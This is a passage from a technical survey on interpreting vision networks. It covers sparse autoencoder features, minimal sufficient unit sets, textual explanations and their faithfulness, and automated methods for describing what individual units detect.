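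The known curve detectors leave gaps at orientations that no single unit covers. The autoencoder found features that match the known units and others that fill several of the gaps. Gorton confirmed this with the same kind of drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues used. The network already contained the missing detectors, spread over several units.

The autoencoder also split mixed units. One unit responds to curves in two very different directions, and the autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each direction and one that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the feature for both directions became weaker and the other two became stronger. This supports the view that the unit mixes two detectors, but it also shows that the features found depend on the penalty the researcher chooses.

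Gorton calls the work a "very early report" and gives examples but doesn't count how many features are interpretable. The work doesn't test whether later layers use the new curve features.

### Features across branches and layers

In the layers with parallel branches, Gorton at first trained each autoencoder on a single branch, such as the one with 5×5 filters. In a later autoencoder trained on the whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. An autoencoder trained on a single branch therefore misses part of many features.

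Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained k-sparse autoencoders on whole layers in the middle of the network. These autoencoders keep the 32 strongest features for each vector and set the others to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. In four of the five layers, the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch mostly concerned animals, shifting from particular poses in the lower layers to particular species in the higher ones. In one layer, colour features drew largely on a 1×1 branch, which makes sense because recognising a colour doesn't require looking at neighbouring positions.

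Bozoukov also traced a circuit of features across three layers. Features for animals facing left and right led to a feature for animals' faces, which led to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. Bozoukov found these links by setting the activation vector most related to a feature to zero, finding the vector in the next layer that changed most, and identifying the feature closest to that vector.

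Removing the vector and observing the change in the next layer gives better evidence than co-occurrence because it tests the effect of changing the network. But this also removes the other features in the vector, and they may have caused the change. Removing only the part fᵢ·dᵢ would be a more precise test. The evidence consists of selected examples, and Bozoukov does not claim to have catalogued the branches.

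### Testing whether sparse features are interpretable

Most recent work on sparse autoencoders for images uses vision transformers. For example, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to CLIP and DINOv2 and treats each feature as a hypothesis to test through controlled experiments.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how interpretable such features are in three transformers: DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP. They divided each image into 16 squares and used a model to describe each square in words. They then had a language model guess what a feature detects from the descriptions and the feature's activations for five images, and use that guess to predict the activations for ten other images. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real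 activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the guess was no help.

The autoencoders accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, transformer and dataset. So an autoencoder can approximate a layer closely even when its features are hard to describe.

The usual quality measures, such as sparsity and the similarity between feature directions, mostly did not agree with each other or with the new score. Chiaburu and colleagues found more similar directions in the sparser autoencoders, although in theory sparse features should have nearly perpendicular directions.

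The new score has limits too. In a survey of 14 images and two features, it correlated with people's results at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. A low score can also result from a poor description of a square rather than an unclear feature. None of the three models is a CNN, so the figures don't measure how interpretable Gorton's features are, but they do show that a low reconstruction error is not enough to establish that features are interpretable.

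### Minimal sets that guarantee the answer

Even when features are well understood, someone explaining a prediction has to decide which ones to mention. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) look for a set of units that is sufficient for the prediction and includes no unnecessary ones. They call these units concepts, but don't require them to have a meaning people can name.

The method applies to the inputs of a linear output layer, and each input must lie between 0 and 1. Let xᵢ be the value of unit i for the image, Δᵢ the difference between its weights for the predicted class and a rival class, and δ the difference between the two biases. If the units in a set S keep their values and all the others may take any value from 0 to 1, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

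Γ(S) = δ + Σ_{i in S} xᵢΔᵢ + Σ_{i not in S} min(0, Δᵢ).

The set is sufficient if Γ(S) is above 0 for every rival. The search starts with all the units and removes them one at a time as long as the set remains sufficient.

In an example with a single rival and δ = 0, three units have values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and weight differences (4, 1, −2). The first unit alone is sufficient, because the worst case is 3.6 + 0 − 2 = 1.6. But if the search removes the first unit before the others, it keeps the second and third, with a worst case of 0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Removing either of these would make the worst case negative. Both sets are minimal, meaning no unit can be dropped, although one is twice as large as the other. The result depends on the order of removal, and finding the smallest set is impractical when there are many units.

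Hoarau and colleagues tested the method on a small CNN that distinguishes cats, dogs and birds using 512 units. The sets contained 354 units on average with the best removal rule and 434 when the search followed the units' numbering. VisionLogic often needed only one input for ResNet-50, but it ignored the remaining inputs instead of allowing them to take any value. Hoarau and colleagues' guarantee covers every combination of values between 0 and 1, including many that no photograph would produce, so the sets are probably larger than they need to be in practice.

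The guarantee also requires a network whose activations have known limits. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so Hoarau and colleagues used a sigmoid, which keeps values between 0 and 1. For other networks, they suggest estimating the limits from sample images, but the guarantee would then be only statistical.

They show users the result by turning the selected units into a heat map with DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. The proof covers only the choice of units, so the highlighted pixels are not guaranteed to produce the same answer on their own. The proof also doesn't establish what the 354 units detect or how the earlier layers computed them.

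## Sentences that justify a prediction

Most people can't interpret a list of 354 units, but anyone can understand "this is a cardinal because it has a red beak and a black face". A second network has to turn the image into such a sentence. Researchers first built networks of this kind to write captions.

### Captioning with attention

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, joined a CNN to a recurrent network, which writes one word at a time and carries a state h from each word to the next. The CNN was a 19-layer VGG, trained on ImageNet and left unchanged. Its 14×14 feature map with 512 channels supplies 196 vectors aᵢ, one per position. To write word t, the system does the following:

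1. Score every position with a small learned network f: eₜᵢ = f(aᵢ, hₜ₋₁).
2. Turn the scores into weights that sum to 1: αₜᵢ = exp(eₜᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₜₖ).
3. Average the vectors with these weights: zₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢ aᵢ.
4. Predict the next word from zₜ, the state and the previous word.

If three positions score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first position contributes most to the average. This weighting is called attention. Xu and colleagues also built a "hard" version, which draws a single position at random according to the weights. On MS COCO, the hard version scored 25.0 and the soft one 24.3 on BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human captions. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 24.6.

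Enlarging the weights to the size of the image gives a map of the region the network used for each word. These maps help explain mistakes. For one photograph, the hard version wrote that a woman was holding a donut and the soft version that she was holding a clock, and the map for "clock" shows which object the network based that word on. The maps are approximate because the receptive fields of neighbouring positions overlap heavily.

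A caption doesn't explain a classification, because the captioning network doesn't classify anything. Putting a caption next to a classifier's answer doesn't help much either. For example, "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

### Sentences that fit both the image and the class

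The grebe example comes from *Generating Visual Explanations* by Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016). They wanted sentences that are true of the particular photograph and also mention what sets the species apart, such as the grebe's red eye.

The generator is a recurrent network with two inputs that describe the bird. One is the feature vector from the last hidden layer of a bird classifier that is 84% accurate on CUB. The other is a vector for the predicted species, computed from the sentences people wrote about that species. The training data consist of five sentences per photograph, which people wrote to describe the bird, not to justify a classification.

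The training loss is

L = L_R − λ · E[R(w̃)], with L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀…wₜ, I, C).

L_R is the usual captioning loss, which is low when the generator assigns a high probability to each next word of the human sentence, given the image I and the class C. (The paper prints it without the minus sign.) In the other term, w̃ is a sentence produced by the generator, and the reward is R(w̃) = p(C | w̃), the probability that a separate classifier assigns to the correct species from the sentence alone. "This is a white bird with grey wings" gets a low reward because it fits many species.

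The reward can't be trained by ordinary gradient descent. The generator picks each word at random from its probabilities, and a small change in a weight either leaves the chosen word as it is or swaps it for another, so the reward has no useful slope. Hendricks and colleagues used a standard identity from reinforcement learning:

∇E[R(w̃)] = E[R(w̃) · ∇log p(w̃)].

The generator writes a sentence, receives a reward, and adjusts its weights to make that sentence more likely, in proportion to the reward. Suppose it ends a sentence with "red eye" 20% of the time and "black wings" 80% of the time, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.1. The expected reward is 0.2·0.6 + 0.8·0.1 = 0.20. Each "red eye" sentence is weighted six times as heavily in the updates as each "black wings" sentence, so over many samples the probability of "red eye" rises. When it reaches 30%, the expected reward is 0.25.

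The sentence classifier that supplies the reward identified the correct species for only 22% of new human-written sentences, though random guessing among 200 species would be right just 0.5% of the time.

The table compares the full system with versions that lack the image, the class or the reward. CIDEr measures how closely a generated sentence matches the human sentences for the same photograph, with more weight on rare phrases. The species rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 species are ranked by how well their human sentences match the generated one. The last column shows how two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs, from best (1) to worst (5).

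| Version | CIDEr | Species rank | Bird watchers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (description) | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Class only (definition) | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Image and class, no reward | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Image and reward, no class | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Image, class and reward | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on every measure, and the reward improved the sentences even when the generator didn't receive the class. The bird watchers preferred the full system's sentences only slightly, since five equally good sentences would each have an average rank of 3. They also ranked the version with the reward but no class last, although it had the second-highest CIDEr score.

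The class-only version never receives the image and writes the same sentence for every photograph of a species, yet it matched the human sentences for individual photographs slightly better than the image-only version did. A generator can therefore match human sentences fairly well by learning what people usually write about a species. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the system a photograph of a cliff swallow with the class "painted bunting", it described a red belly and a blue head, which are the bunting's colours.

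### Checking that the named parts are there

To catch such errors, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, added a "phrase critic" to the 2016 generator:

1. Generate 100 candidate sentences for the photograph.
2. Extract the phrases that describe parts, such as "red beak" and "black face".
3. Use an existing localisation model to find the best-matching box for each phrase, with a score for the match.
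4. Feed the phrases, boxes and scores to the critic, which computes one relevance score for the sentence.
5. Discard sentences that the generator considers very improbable, and keep the one with the highest relevance.

The localisation scores can't simply be averaged, because a correct box for a belly tends to score lower than a correct box for an eye. The critic learns to put them on a common scale from pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair is true of the photograph, and the other has altered attributes, for example "black head" instead of "red head". The loss is

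max(0, S_false − S_true + 1),

which is zero once the true sentence scores at least 1 higher than the false one. With scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is still 0.5.

Crowd workers then judged whether each phrase fitted the image in 2,000 photographs. The share of correct phrases rose only from 76.6% to 78.0%, but the share of sentences with no wrong phrase rose from 52.1% to 62.0% (the paper's text gives 51.5% and 59.7%). Picking the sentence with the highest average localisation score, without the critic, did slightly worse than the original generator. In one case this method chose a sentence that gave the bird both a white eye and a red eye.

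Nearly four in ten sentences still contained an error. One sentence described a "red beak" on a bird whose black beak was holding a red fruit. In other cases a correct phrase was paired with the wrong box, as with the neck of a bird clinging upright to a trunk. Boxes for beaks contained the marked beak position 96% of the time, but boxes for eyes contained the eye only 57% of the time, less often than without the critic.

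The critic was also tested on ordinary captions, some of which contained one wrong word. It judged 87.0% correctly, compared with 64.1% for the best earlier method. It can also help explain why a bird is not a similar species. For a photograph of a crested auklet, it looks for the attribute of the similar species that is hardest to find in the image, and the system writes that the bird is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

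*Believing without Seeing* (2025) applies much the same check to current vision-language models. A model turns an explanation into questions about the image, and another step answers them using the image.

All these checks compare the sentence with the image, not with how the classifier made its prediction. If the bird classifier had also mistaken the red fruit for part of the beak, a perfect critic would reject "red beak" even though it would be the faithful explanation.

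### Text together with a visual pointer

Descriptions are poor training data for explanations, so Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected two datasets of explanations in *Multimodal Explanations*. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about images, such as "Is this a healthy meal?" ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for photographs of 397 activities. People wrote these by completing the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". For part of each test set, people also outlined the image regions that justified the answer.

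Their system has an answering part and an explaining part. The answering part uses attention to weight the positions of a ResNet-152 feature map, then picks an answer. The explaining part takes the image, the question and the answer, computes its own attention map, and writes a sentence from the features it selects. This second map is the visual pointer, and it is trained only on the written explanations and the answers, not on the outlines.

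In one test, raters compared generated sentences with human ones without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of generated sentences they judged at least as good as the human ones. In another test, people guessed whether the system had answered correctly, which it had in half of the cases. They saw the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer.

| Version | As good as human: questions | activities | Guessed correctly: questions | activities |
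|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Trained on descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Trained on reasons, no pointer | 40.1% | 21.4% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Trained on reasons, with pointer | 45.1% | 38.2% | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The pointer clearly improves the text. The ratings flatter the system somewhat, since they cover only cases that it had answered correctly.

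Park and colleagues also argue that the text improves the pointing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the pointer's rank correlation with the human outlines was 0.34 for questions and 0.39 for activities, while the answering part's attention map scored 0.22 and 0.01. But the two maps come from different parts of the system, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Users also see a more plausible map than the one that helped determine the answer, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. For activities, the map that helped determine the answer had almost nothing in common with the regions people marked, while the map shown to the user resembled them fairly well.

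The guessing test has a similar weakness. The explaining part is given the system's answer, so its sentence can reveal that answer. When the system wrongly answered "vacuuming", the sentence justified vacuuming, and anyone who knew the correct activity could see the mismatch. People can therefore do well on this test even if the stated reasons did not influence the system's answer.

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to close the gap between the two maps. Their controller is a CNN with attention that predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashcam video, and a recurrent network writes sentences such as "The car slows down because it is about to merge with the busy highway". They compared three arrangements. With strong alignment, the text generator receives the very features that the controller's attention selected.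 With weak alignment, it has its own attention map β, and training penalises the distance from the controller's map α:

L_align = λ Σᵢ αᵢ (log αᵢ − log βᵢ).

If the controller puts 0.8 of its weight on a traffic light and 0.2 on a pavement, and the text generator splits its weight evenly between them, the sum is 0.8·ln 1.6 + 0.2·ln 0.4 = 0.19. The sum is zero when the maps agree. The third arrangement has no alignment, and Kim and colleagues call its output rationalisation.

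Alignment generally brought the sentences closer to human explanations. But those explanations came from people who watched a human driver and imagined themselves as driving instructors. They covered 6,984 videos with 77 hours of driving. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can provide the controller's real reasons as training data. Alignment also determines only where the text generator looks. If the generator and the controller both attend to a junction, the controller may be reacting to the brake lights of the car ahead while the sentence gives a red traffic light as the reason.

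### Why a true sentence can be a false explanation

Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016. They distinguished introspection, which reports how a network reached its answer ("because filter 2 has a high activation"), from justification, which shows that the answer fits the visible evidence. They chose justification because it is more useful to people who don't know how the system works.

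The word "because" can lead a user to mistake a justification for introspection. Suppose a classifier's feature vector records whether a photograph shows a red eye (e) and open water (w), and the classifier's score for "western grebe" is 0·e + 3·w. The text generator receives the same vector and learns to write "because it has a red eye", since people who describe grebes often mention the red eye. The sentence is true of the bird and typical of the species, and the phrase critic would accept it, even though the eye's colour had no effect on the score.

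Access to the classifier's features doesn't prevent this, because a feature vector contains a lot of information that the final layer doesn't use for a given class. More human text doesn't prevent it either, because people don't write about shortcuts they haven't noticed. A generator trained on human descriptions would probably attribute the dog predictions of Clark and colleagues' watermark networks to ears and snouts.

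One can test a justification by changing the image. If a model's explanation for answering "zoo" cites a fence, for example, painting out the fence should affect the answer. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) automates this test for models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. The procedure extracts the visual concepts from an explanation, edits them in the picture with an image generator, asks the question again, and scores how consistently the answer and the explanation change. On 120 examples, it revealed substantial gaps in faithfulness in several models.

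However, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the explanation was false, because the fence may have contributed even if the animals alone were enough. A drop in the model's confidence would show that the fence contributed partially.

### Tying the words to the network

A stricter approach is to make the text depend on the network's own computation. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, used human text to shape a network during training. Their network writes captions for short videos. From about 40 human descriptions per clip, a statistical model extracted 100 topics, each a group of related words such as "road, street, drive". The loss is

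L = −log p(y | x) + λ ‖f(v) − s‖²,

where y is the caption, x the video, v the average of the network's video features, s a list of ones and zeros for the topics present, and f a small network that predicts them. Training thus pushes the features to carry the topics.

For each topic in a video, Dong and colleagues found the unit that lowered the topic's prediction most when set to zero, and named the unit after that topic. This ablation tests what the unit contributes to f, not to the caption. A unit could matter a great deal for predicting "road" and very little for writing the word. The CNN, a GoogLeNet, stayed fixed, so only the recurrent layers above it became more readable.

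*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) explains trained classifiers that take both images and text. It trains the explanation generator with interchange interventions, which copy internal activations recorded on one input into the network while it processes another. If the swap changes the classifier's answer, a faithful stand-in's answer should change in the same way. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that their generator forms a causal abstraction of the classifier, meaning a simpler model whose parts respond to interventions as the classifier's do. It scored better than other methods on their measure of causal faithfulness. Responding to interventions as the classifier does is a much stronger requirement than agreeing with human sentences, but even when the internal states match, some words in the explanation may not convey the right state to a reader.

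### Phrases chosen without annotated explanations

Recent methods for ordinary image classifiers need no human explanations at all. They choose short phrases from a list instead of writing sentences. The starting point is a method called Text-To-Concept, which learns a linear map from a classifier's feature vector z to CLIP's vector for the same image:

h(z) = Wz + b.

CLIP places images and phrases in the same space, so after this step one can measure how well any phrase fits the classifier's features. But the best-fitting phrase describes whatever dominates the picture, such as "cushions" for one photograph that a network classified as a cat.

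*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents TEXTER, which first narrows the features down to those behind the prediction. It uses integrated gradients to find the six units that contribute most to the class score, generates a synthetic image that activates them strongly, and looks for phrases that fit this image. For the cat, it chose "whisker spots". A language model given the class name and a vision-language model given both the class name and the photograph supply the 130 candidate phrases for each prediction.

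A ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the synthetic images to the class of the original photograph, so they preserve what the class score depends on. For a vision transformer, the figure was 11%. A sparse autoencoder raised the transformer's figure to 99% but lowered the figures for the three CNNs by 9 to 31 percentage points.

Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases from TEXTER and Text-To-Concept with both the synthetic images and the original photographs. TEXTER's phrases matched the synthetic images better, which is to be expected because TEXTER chooses its phrases by comparing them with those images. Text-To-Concept's phrases matched the original photographs better for all five networks.

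The other test is more informative. A segmentation model marks the region that a phrase refers to, and the researchers gradually delete that region from the photograph or insert it into a blank image while recording the class score. Deletion should lower the score and insertion should raise it. These are the averages for ResNet-50 on 100 photographs:

| Phrases | Score during insertion | Score during deletion |
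|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the list | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |

TEXTER's lead over random phrases is small here, though it was larger for the other two CNNs. Text-To-Concept did no better than chance. The test is coarse because "cat body" and "striped pattern" mark nearly the same pixels, so it can't show which one the network uses. Yamauchi and colleagues write that robust and widely accepted tests of faithfulness for textual explanations "remain underdeveloped".

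Their next method, FaithTrace, drops the synthetic images. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, ask how the class score would change if the classifier's features moved towards a phrase. Let s(z, t) be the similarity between h(z) and CLIP's vector for phrase t. The direction in which it grows fastest is v = ∂s/∂z, and the phrase's influence on the score g_c of class c is

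influence = ∇g_c(z) · v/‖v‖.

In a ResNet the last layer is linear, so ∇g_c is the weight vector of the class. Suppose this vector is (2, −1). A phrase with direction (0.6, −0.8) has an influence of 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, and one with direction (0.6, 0.8) has an influence of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. FaithTrace reports the phrases with the highest influence. For a brambling, a small finch, it gave "orange mottled plumage", whereas the older methods gave "feeding on ground" and "birdseed".

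On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the top phrase for ResNet-50 had a mean influence of 0.060 with FaithTrace, 0.031 with TEXTER and 0.014 with Text-To-Concept. FaithTrace was bound to win this comparison, because all three methods choose from the same list and FaithTrace picks the phrase with the highest influence. It also won when the researchers moved the features by larger steps and recorded the network's confidence, but those steps follow the same directions as the influence measure.

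In 85.5% of cases, moving the features towards a random phrase from the list lowered the class score, even though other models had written the list to describe that class. Perhaps the classifier doesn't use most of what people would mention, or perhaps the directions don't capture what the phrases mean. If the directions are at fault, a high influence is weak evidence about the phrase. To check the directions, Yamauchi and colleagues generated images from the shifted features. The image for "vibrant blue plumage" showed blue, feathery textures, but they present only a few examples.

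FaithTrace looks most useful for explaining mistakes. When a network classified a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron, older methods produced phrases such as "bird in motion", while FaithTrace selected "wetland habitat". Most of the heron photographs in the training set do show wetlands, so a good hypothesis is that the network relied on the background. Replacing the wetland in the photograph, as in Ding and colleagues' procedure, could test this by showing whether the network still classifies the bird as a heron.

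## Sentences that describe what a filter detects

A phrase such as "wetland habitat" may explain one prediction without describing any single filter. A description of a filter has to fit its responses to many images. Network Dissection's fixed list of concepts does not include ones such as splashes of water. Since 2022, researchers have used captioning and language models to describe units more freely, and have had to work out how to judge the descriptions.

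### Choosing the most informative phrase

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced a method called MILAN. It collects the 15 images that activate a unit most and marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. If E is this set of regions, MILAN looks for the description d that maximises

log p(d|E) − log p(d).

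Here p(d|E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit at all. The difference between their logarithms is called pointwise mutual information.

Suppose the regions show dogs' ears. "An animal" has a probability of 0.2 for these regions and 0.1 in general, so it scores log 2, or 0.69. "A dog's ear" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001, so it scores log 50, or 3.91. The more specific phrase scores higher, although people are less likely to write it.

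Two learned models estimate the probabilities. The first adapts the attention-based captioning network of Xu and colleagues to describe what several regions have in common. The second is a small language model. To train them, Hernandez and colleagues had people describe the top regions of about 20,000 units from seven networks, collecting three descriptions per unit.

The formula produced clumsy phrases because subtracting log p(d) also penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied that term by 0.2 and used the result only to rank 50 candidates from the captioning model. The smaller weight also weakens the preference for specific phrases. In the example, "an animal" now scores −1.15 and "a dog's ear" −1.61, so the vague phrase ranks higher. The specific phrase would rank higher only with a multiplier above 0.30.

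The table shows how closely the descriptions matched human ones, measured by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts. MILAN's training data included nothing from the network being tested.

| Network and training images | Logical formulas | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
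| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Mutual information helped in every case, though only slightly in the last. Some failures were odd, such as MILAN describing brass instruments as "noodle dishes". It also described a unit as "athletes" when people had labelled it "the crowd", because it described the surroundings instead of the marked regions.

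The people and MILAN described the same 15 images per unit, so their agreement doesn't show that a description fits the unit's other responses. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and argue that the real test is whether the descriptions are useful.

### Auditing and editing a network

Researchers can use MILAN's descriptions to check what a network has learned about people. Hernandez and colleagues searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching units by hand. They found 213 face units in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet and 142, only a third fewer, in networks trained on a version with all faces blurred for privacy. Some of those 142 seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

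Researchers can also use these descriptions to remove a shortcut that a network has learned. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training photographs. On test photographs with a random class name in the corner, accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without any text. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as detectors of text, words or letters. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost to the text.

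They deleted the text units in order, starting with those that mattered least for ordinary accuracy. Deleting units of every kind in the same order gained less than one point, so the descriptions contributed something. However, they chose the number 13 using results on the misleading photographs. Without that information, the gain was 3.1 points.

They also deleted units from an ImageNet network in an order based on the wording of the units' descriptions. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions. Deleting units whose descriptions combined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", reduced accuracy less than deleting randomly chosen units.

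### Word lists, language models and weighted sums

Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) describes units without the 60,000 human descriptions that MILAN depends on. Instead, it uses CLIP to score how well each phrase in a list fits each image. It records the unit's mean activation for the same images and picks the phrase whose scores best match the activations. For example, suppose a unit's activations for three images are 9, 1 and 0. If CLIP's scores for those images are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10 for "snow" and 0.11, 0.28 and 0.12 for "dog", *CLIP-Dissect* names the unit "snow". The list can contain any words, and changing it requires no new labels.

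Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, returns to free text but uses existing models instead of training its own:

1. Crop the images around the regions where the unit is active, and add the crops to the collection.
2. Caption the images that activate the unit most, and have a GPT model summarise the captions into a few candidate descriptions.
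3. Generate new images from each candidate, and keep the candidate whose images activate the unit best.

*DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) describes the features at one position of one image rather than a single unit's responses. It tr, ains a small network to turn these features into a prompt for an unchanged language model. For one photograph, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 gave "pizza on a wooden table" and a lower layer gave "a plate of food at the table". The small network learned from three million ordinary captions, so some of the wording may reflect what captions usually mention rather than what the layer represents. When DeViL was trained on the human descriptions of units that Hernandez and colleagues collected, its descriptions matched them more closely than MILAN's did.

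Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replaced the single phrase with a weighted sum that predicts the activation itself:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · P(cᵢ|x),

where P(cᵢ|x) is the probability that image x shows concept cᵢ. One unit's explanation begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For a photograph with a probability of 0.9 for "ski" and 0.5 for "sled", these terms predict 2.34 + 0.99 = 3.33.

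The probabilities come from image labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first fit a regression with a penalty that sets most of them to zero. They then add one concept at a time from the most promising candidates and stop at ten, or earlier if another concept would hardly improve the prediction. They fit the weights to all activations, from weakest to strongest.

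### An agent that runs experiments

A person who suspects that a unit detects bow ties could test this by comparing its responses to pictures with and without them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that automates such tests. MAIA gives a vision-language model tools for finding the photographs that activate a unit, generating and editing images, and measuring the unit's response. The model writes a short program that uses these tools, receives the results, and revises its guess about what the unit detects.

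The photographs that activate a unit most might all show dogs wearing bow ties. The agent MAIA could generate an image of a cat with a bow tie and edit the tie out of one of the dog photographs. If the cat activates the unit and the edited dog doesn't, "bow tie" is a better description than "dog". A fixed set of photographs may not contain the images needed to tell the two apart. MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts on a set of units that included artificial ones with known descriptions.

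Later systems kept this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lets the model's code reuse results from earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label the units of sparse autoencoders and concept bottlenecks, and prompts it for a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### Naming units with an ontology

Concept induction uses formal logic instead of a language model. It takes images that activate a unit strongly, images that barely activate it, and a background ontology (a hierarchy of concepts and their relations). It then searches for a logical expression that is true of the strongly activating images and false of the others.

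Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied this to an Inception network trained on ten kinds of scene. The positive images reached at least 80% of a unit's highest activation, and the negative ones at most 20%. The ontology linked the objects that people had labelled in each photograph to a concept hierarchy based on Wikipedia. The search ranks expressions by coverage:

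coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / (all positives and negatives).

An expression that fits 18 of 20 positive images and 3 of 30 negative ones has a coverage of (18 + 27)/50 = 0.9.

Sen Sarma and colleagues then tested each label on new photographs from a web image search. They confirmed a label if at least 80% of its photographs activated the unit. They confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 units, and 29 of these units also responded significantly more to photographs for their own label than to photographs for other labels. An earlier study with a different network and dataset had confirmed 19.

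Some confirmed names fit their units much better than others. The unit named "crosswalk" had a median activation of 3.20 on photographs of crosswalks and 0 on photographs for other labels. For the "fence" unit, the medians were 3.07 and 1.61. That difference is significant, but the unit clearly responds to much more than fences. All 64 units come from a fully connected layer near the output, and six of the 32 confirmed units are named "snowy mountain", one of the ten classes. These names therefore describe the network's outputs more than its intermediate steps.

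Dalal and colleagues applied the method to convolutional filters to study background bias. CNNs trained on agricultural photographs can often classify them from a 20×20-pixel patch that shows little or no plant. On a crop-versus-weed dataset, accuracy on such patches was 86% to 92%, compared with 50% for guessing, although uneven class sizes explain part of the difference. Dalal and colleagues wanted to know which visual properties of these patches the filters respond to.

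Their ontology contains measurements divided into intervals, so an explanation might be that a certain texture measure lies between 0.105 and 0.150. A link between a unit and a property counted as confirmed if it was statistically significant on new images and had at least a medium effect. A confirmed link can still be loose, because a medium effect means that an image with the property activates the unit more than an image without it in about two of three comparisons.

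Measures of edges had the highest confirmation rate, at 64.5%, followed by two kinds of texture measure at 60.9% and 48.5%. Properties of whole objects, such as their number and area, had a rate of only 8.5%. The confirmation rate did not rise consistently with background bias. It was 28.0% for flowers, where the bias was weak, 40.5% for sugarcane, where it was moderate, and 19.2% for cassava, where it was strong. Counting nameable units is therefore a poor way to tell whether a network relies on the background.

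### Testing descriptions on generated images

A web search can't supply photographs for every description, but an image generator can produce pictures for almost any phrase. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used this to compare methods for describing units. They generate images from a description, record the unit's activations, and compare them with its activations on ordinary control photographs. One score is the AUC, the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control does. The other is the mean activation difference:

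MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls.

If the controls give 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two generated images give 3.5 and 5, the generated image is higher in seven of eight pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. The MAD is (4.25 − 2.5)/1.29 = 1.36.

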